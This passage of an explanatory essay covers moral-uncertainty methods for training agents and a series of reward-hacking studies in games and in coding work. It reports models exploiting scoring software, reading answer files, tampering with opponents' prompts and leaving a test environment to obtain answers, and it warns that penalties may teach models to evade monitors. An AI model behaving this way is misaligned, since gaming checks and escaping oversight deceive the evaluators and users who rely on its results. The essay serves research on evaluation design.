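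LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics and to say whose values they mean. They allow that it might be possible to benchmark social conventions, since these aren't claimed to be objective. The same reasoning should apply to a stated rule in a game, because researchers can count the ghosts Pac-Man eats without assuming anything about moral truth. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the label "ethical Pac-Man" than to the measurements.

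In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin take a less sweeping view of ETHICS, a widely cited benchmark for language models. They suggest that a valid test needs a clear understanding of ethics and of how it relates to what researchers can observe.

### Training an agent that is unsure about ethics

Researchers can also build moral disagreement into the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to act on several ethical theories at once, giving each theory a *credence*, or probability of being correct.

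One of the gridworlds is based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it towards two others or pushes a large man into its path. The utilitarian values are based on harm to everyone, while the deontological values are based only on harm the agent causes, with pushing someone rated as especially bad.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
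|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

The simplest method multiplies each value by the agent's credence in the theory and adds the results. At 50% credence each, pushing scores −2.5, diverting −1.5 and doing nothing −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. But the deontological numbers have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by ten leaves that theory's ranking of the options unchanged but changes the totals to −20.5, −6 and −2.5, so the agent does nothing.

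*Variance voting* removes this dependence on units by rescaling each theory's values before adding them:

$$\text{vote}(a) = \sum_i C_i \, \frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the credence in theory *i*, *Q<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the value of action *a* under that theory, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average of these values over the available actions, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* measures their spread. In a full game, the method averages the spread over many situations, but the calculation is simpler for a single decision.

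| Action | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Vote at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%, and multiplying the deontological values by ten no longer changes the result. The trained agents behaved similarly, choosing this compromise when the credences were fairly close.

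Ecoffet and Lehman also tried *Nash voting*, in which a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes. These agents learned to put all their votes on their favourite action. The theory with slightly more credence therefore determined the outcome alone, and the compromise almost never won.

Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism must choose between diverting a trolley, which harms one person, and letting it hit five. The agent diverts the trolley. If it is also given a "doomsday" button that would harm 300 people, which both theories rank last, it does nothing. The button spreads out the utilitarian values so much that the difference between one victim and five almost disappears after rescaling. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in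 trained agents and connect it to Arrow's theorem, which implies that every voting method of this kind must give up some desirable property.

The experiments show that an agent can act on more than one moral view, which answers the claim that disagreement makes such training impossible. Someone must still choose the theories, the credences, the values and the voting method. LaCroix's objection to dilemmas is weaker here because Ecoffet and Lehman used the trolley problem to compare ways of compromising, which did not require a correct answer. They suggest extending the work to existing video games by giving weight to the characters' welfare and rights. A ghost could then have different moral standing under different theories, although the researchers would still have to invent that standing.

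### Unfamiliar cases

A vegan Pac-Man agent meets the same rule in the same kind of situation thousands of times. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that the real world has a "long tail" of rare situations that no set of examples can cover, so benchmarks of ethics would fail even if moral facts existed. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game, but elsewhere an unfamiliar situation can lead to someone getting hurt. Similarly, Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbids robots to harm humans, but Tennant and colleagues point out that nobody has yet managed to define "harm" for a robot that may end up in any situation.

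Games can't reproduce that variety, but they do let researchers create unfamiliar cases cheaply and check the result. Hiding the opponent in Pong was a test of this kind. Tennant and colleagues also recommend measuring outcomes that the agent's reward did not include. One of their examples is a two-player game in which an agent's reward depends on how equal the players' payoffs, *a* and *b*, are:

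$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

The agent gets the full reward of 1 whether the two players earn 3 points each or only 1 point each. The reward doesn't show that both players are worse off in the second case, so researchers also need to record the total payoff.

The long-tail argument is right that success in a game gives little assurance about situations outside it. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't make an agent keep a simple rule when software detects every breach will probably struggle where breaches are harder to detect. But a failure may be due to one algorithm or one choice of penalties, as when DQN did badly with penalties that worked for PPO.

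### Which claims can a game experiment support?

A game experiment can support a claim about compliance if it names the rule and reports how often the agent broke it. For example, a DQN agent with a restraining bolt ate one ghost every 112 games. This claim doesn't depend on a theory of ethics, and another laboratory can check it. The experiment should also report the number of games won, since an agent can avoid breaking the rule by hardly playing.

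An experiment can also measure how much an agent's performance drops when it follows the rule, provided that researchers say whether performance means points or games won. One can rise while the other falls, as happened with that agent.

To support a claim that an agent is robust, researchers need to test it on changes it did not train on, such as a new maze, different ghost colours or a more valuable ghost. They should also say whether the agent kept learning after the change, because a fixed policy and a learning one can respond very differently to it. Even a strong result would cover only the kinds of change they tested, and would not show that the agent could recognise a new kind of harm.

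## Do the lessons hold for AI systems built on language models?

An agent trained from scratch on a video game does not know what its designers intended. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because nothing in its training indicated that there was a race. A language model has been trained on text about races and cheating, and it can usually state what the person who set a task wants, but it may still do something else.

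METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model instead wrote code that found the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. METR then asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks, it consistently judged that its exploits were what the user wanted.)

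The boat lacked information that a reward for progress round the course would have supplied, whereas o3 had the information but did not act on it. METR also points out that a model receives no reward during an evaluation, so the exploit is probably a habit from training, where high scores were rewarded however the model got them. Similarly, a trained Pac-Man policy goes on sparing ghosts however many points they are now worth.

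Language models also allow a different remedy, because a person can tell them not to cheat. METR tried this on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists, though the scenario was contrived enough that o3 may have treated it as unreal. If models take some tests for games in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge, as METR suggests they might, then o3 is more like a speedrunner than like the boat.

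Penalties also become riskier. In Pac-Man, software detects every time an agent eats a ghost, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by not eating ghosts. A monitor for cheating in a language model's work will miss some of it, and METR warns that deducting reward for the cheating it detects may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR prefers to fix the scoring software.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

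*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two kinds of agent, because it used a language model to help train an agent to play the game NetHack. In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. It earned 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing along the way, which is far too little guidance for an agent that starts by acting at random.

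The researchers therefore added a second reward. NetHack often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as the death of a monster. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. A reward model learned from its choices, just as the Atari reward models learned from people's. An ordinary RL agent then trained on a weighted sum of the two:

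$$r = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{language model}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{task}}$$

It succeeded in about 30% of games, although Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

When the researchers looked at the games, they found that the agent was earning the points without looking for the Oracle. According to Dharna and colleagues, it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the character hallucinate, so that every monster takes on a new random appearance at each step. The software that awarded the 50 points checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent. If a neighbouring monster had a 1 in 400 chance (an invented figure) of looking like the Oracle at each step, an agent that kept one beside it for 1,000 steps would succeed about 92% of the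 time.

Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of failure "misalignment by composition". It came from maximising the language model's reward together with the task's own. Agents trained only on the language model's reward played more like people, killing more monsters and surviving for longer.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that systems like Llama 2 "supercharge" the old failures. The NetHack case supports a weaker claim. Llama 2 never played the game, and nobody asked it whether a hallucinated Oracle should count. The player was an RL agent with no better representation of the goal than the boat agent had. The language model improved exploration, which led the agent to a loophole that weaker methods had missed.

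Another of their examples partly supports the opposite view. OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating online videos of people, and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found a glitch that put an item in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. A version whose training had focused on the first few minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch. The researchers think it could already make the real item, which it could use to earn more reward later. If so, human knowledge can protect an agent from an exploit by making it easier to earn rewards as intended.

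### Language models in a boat race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao put language models in control of the player. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. One environment, Boat Race, is a miniature CoastRunners. The boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress round the track. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but did not mention a race.

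| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

GPT-5 mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it looks more like bad play than a successful exploit, because the loop earned less than half the visible reward that Qwen3 Thinking earned by completing laps. Hidden scores can also be misleadingly high. In a gridworld with an off-switch, Qwen3 Thinking got an excellent safety score because it mistook the switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

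The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models on the visible reward alone. Before training, the models played badly and showed no such gap between visible reward and hidden score. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points in Boat Race by moving back and forth over one arrow, with a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50, so this strategy was a local optimum, like dying on Level 1 of Road Runner. The researchers attribute it to the models' initial competence: they could read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, and settled on it before they had tried a lap. In another gridworld, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome.

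These models had general knowledge about races, but little in the prompt would lead them to use it. The experiment therefore shows that a language model trained on a poor proxy can fail much as an Atari agent does. It is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when its prompt states the designer's intention.

### Planting exploits in word games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested models that did have the rules. They took 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the model access to files as well as the game. The files contained planted exploits that software could detect automatically. Some single-player games had a file containing the answer, or program code with a visible bug. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

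Each model completed five runs of each game in each set-up, with three consecutive plays per run. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model used the exploit at least once.

| Model | Answer file | Bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edit opponent's text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
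| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 40 | 31 | 3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 8 | 34 | 31 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 29 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 24 | 40 | 27 | 3 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 6 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56 | 32 | 26 | 0 | 28.5 |

Roth and colleagues also tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found that exploits generally became more common when the puzzles were made harder. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced them in all five models but did not eliminate them. That is more encouraging than METR's result with o3, although the models and tasks were different. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less under that pressure.

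The researchers also describe cheating as "addictive", because a model that used the answer file once in a series of ten Wordle games almost always used it again. A simpler explanation is that the model retained information from the earlier games, including the file's location.

How much of this counts as cheating is debatable. The instructions in the main tests required models to follow the rules of the game but did not forbid opening other files, and just opening the answer file counted as an exploit. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake. But they also publish reasoning in which models acknowledge a rule and then plan to get round it, so at least some of the exploits were deliberate.

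### The same behaviour outside games

Two other 2026 studies used ordinary computer work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, with the kinds of shortcuts that real test systems often leave open. One job, picking out certain records from a large log, normally takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, finishing the job in two steps.

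Every job came in a standard version and a harder one with the same shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that used a shortcut.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
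| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose for all 13 models on the harder version. The increase for the best two is small enough to be chance, but chance doesn't explain the rise across all 13.

Developers built DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model. They refined V3 mainly with examples of good answers and R1-Zero with RL, and R1-Zero used shortcuts over 20 times as often as V3. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that RL is associated with more reward hacking, but doesn't call it a clean test of RL alone. The comparison can't show whether RL taught R1-Zero to exploit tests or V3's examples taught V3 not to.

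To close loopholes, Thaman restricted which files the models could reach, protected the scoring software and checked intermediate steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The StarCraft developers had also closed a loophole by changing how their software handled the edge of the battlefield.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) examines what models do when there is nothing left to exploit. The study used 20 difficult problems from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Programmers had already solved all of them, so later versions of each project contain the answers. Gui removed those versions, cut off the internet and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each problem three times: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash, MiniMax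 M2.7 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

Nearly all of the models searched for the missing answer, usually after trying to solve the problem honestly and getting stuck. Some searched only the project's history, while others also searched the rest of the machine. On the last ten problems in Gui's list, each MiniMax model searched on nine. Kimi K2.7 Code searched on one, and Gui thinks checking the installed software was a normal part of that task. Claude Opus 4.8, a ninth model used as a baseline, did nothing suspicious on any of the 20 problems apart from the same kind of check.

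Gui interprets the searches as a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training environments that leak their answers. This is plausible, since the models kept searching where there was nothing to find, but the study did not compare models with different training. Gui also chose the problems for their difficulty, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is. Nor do the results from the 30 test games in MACHIAVELLI.

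Such behaviour also occurs outside tests built to reveal it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under evaluation left their test environment to obtain the test's answers. The company classes this as reward hacking and compares it with the boat-racing agent.

### What carries over from games

Rates of cheating don't carry over from one setting to another. Researchers have tested o3 more widely than most models, and its cheating rates range from less than 1% to almost 90%. One of these results is a chess figure from Palisade Research, which *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tests, reports.

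| Setting | Runs in which o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| Chess, when outmatched | 88% |
| METR's research-engineering tasks | Over 30% |
| Roth's text games, average of four exploits | 16% |
| Thaman's computer tasks, standard version | 11.8% |
| METR's general software tasks | 0.7% |

METR found far less cheating on general software tasks than the chess result alone would suggest. The studies also differ in what they count as cheating and as a run. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns against pooling such figures into one rate.

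The broader patterns hold up better. Training strengthens whatever raises the measured reward, so a gap between the measure and the goal is dangerous with a language model, as it was with the boat. Exploits become more common as honest success gets harder, in both Wordle and data processing, and Gui's coding problems fit the same pattern. Repairing the environment helps with both game agents and language models.

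Other lessons depend on features that only the games have. The Pong agent relied on its opponent's paddle because it learned to read the screen without any information about what a paddle was for, whereas a language model can start out able to explain the rules of Pong. Pac-Man's rule is also completely definite, whereas researchers can be unsure what counts as misbehaviour in a language model. In one of METR's coding tasks, o3 often tried to read answers from the machine, although none were stored there. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledges that looking for something that doesn't exist may not be cheating.

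People can give a language model instructions, ask about its intentions and read its reasoning, none of which is possible with a DQN. But a language model can also produce a respectable justification for breaking a rule. In Thaman's study, 72% of exploits by models with readable reasoning came with an explicit rationale, which typically presented the shortcut as a matter of efficiency. Anyone relying on the reasoning to catch exploits would have missed the other 28%.

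### What would show that games predict conduct elsewhere?

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same models in games and in ordinary work, and checking whether those that cheat more in one also cheat more in the other. The 2026 studies don't allow this comparison, because o3 is the only model tested in both Roth's and Thaman's benchmarks, and Gui tested none of the models in either.

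Even results within games give some reason for doubt. Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested, the correlation between using the answer file and using the bug is about 0.01. The low correlation is partly noise, because each figure for the bug comes from only about 25 runs. Still, if a model's use of one exploit in a word game predicts so little about its use of another, it would be surprising if it predicted much about the model's conduct in an office.

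A good comparison would also have to account for ability. Models cheat more on tasks they find hard, so a strong model may look honest in an easy game because it has no need to cheat. Researchers would need to adjust the difficulty to each model's ability, or compare models that succeed equally often without exploits.

Even a strong correlation would show only that games are a useful test. To find out whether they are also useful for training, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same game, one with a rule that lowers the score and one without. They would then give both copies unrelated tasks with loopholes that neither had seen. There is already some evidence that exploitative behaviour spreads in this way. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained on harmless exploits went on to find new ones, and in some cases to behave harmfully in unrelated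 ways. Whether restraint spreads as easily is a separate question, and Çağatan and Zhao leave for future work even whether their gridworld failures transfer to coding agents.

The results would be hard to interpret without the details that *EvalSafetyGap* asks for, including the number of independent runs, whether the model could see the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed. The last is easy to overlook. Gui's models had no answer to find, so a benchmark that counted only successful exploits would have recorded none for any of them.
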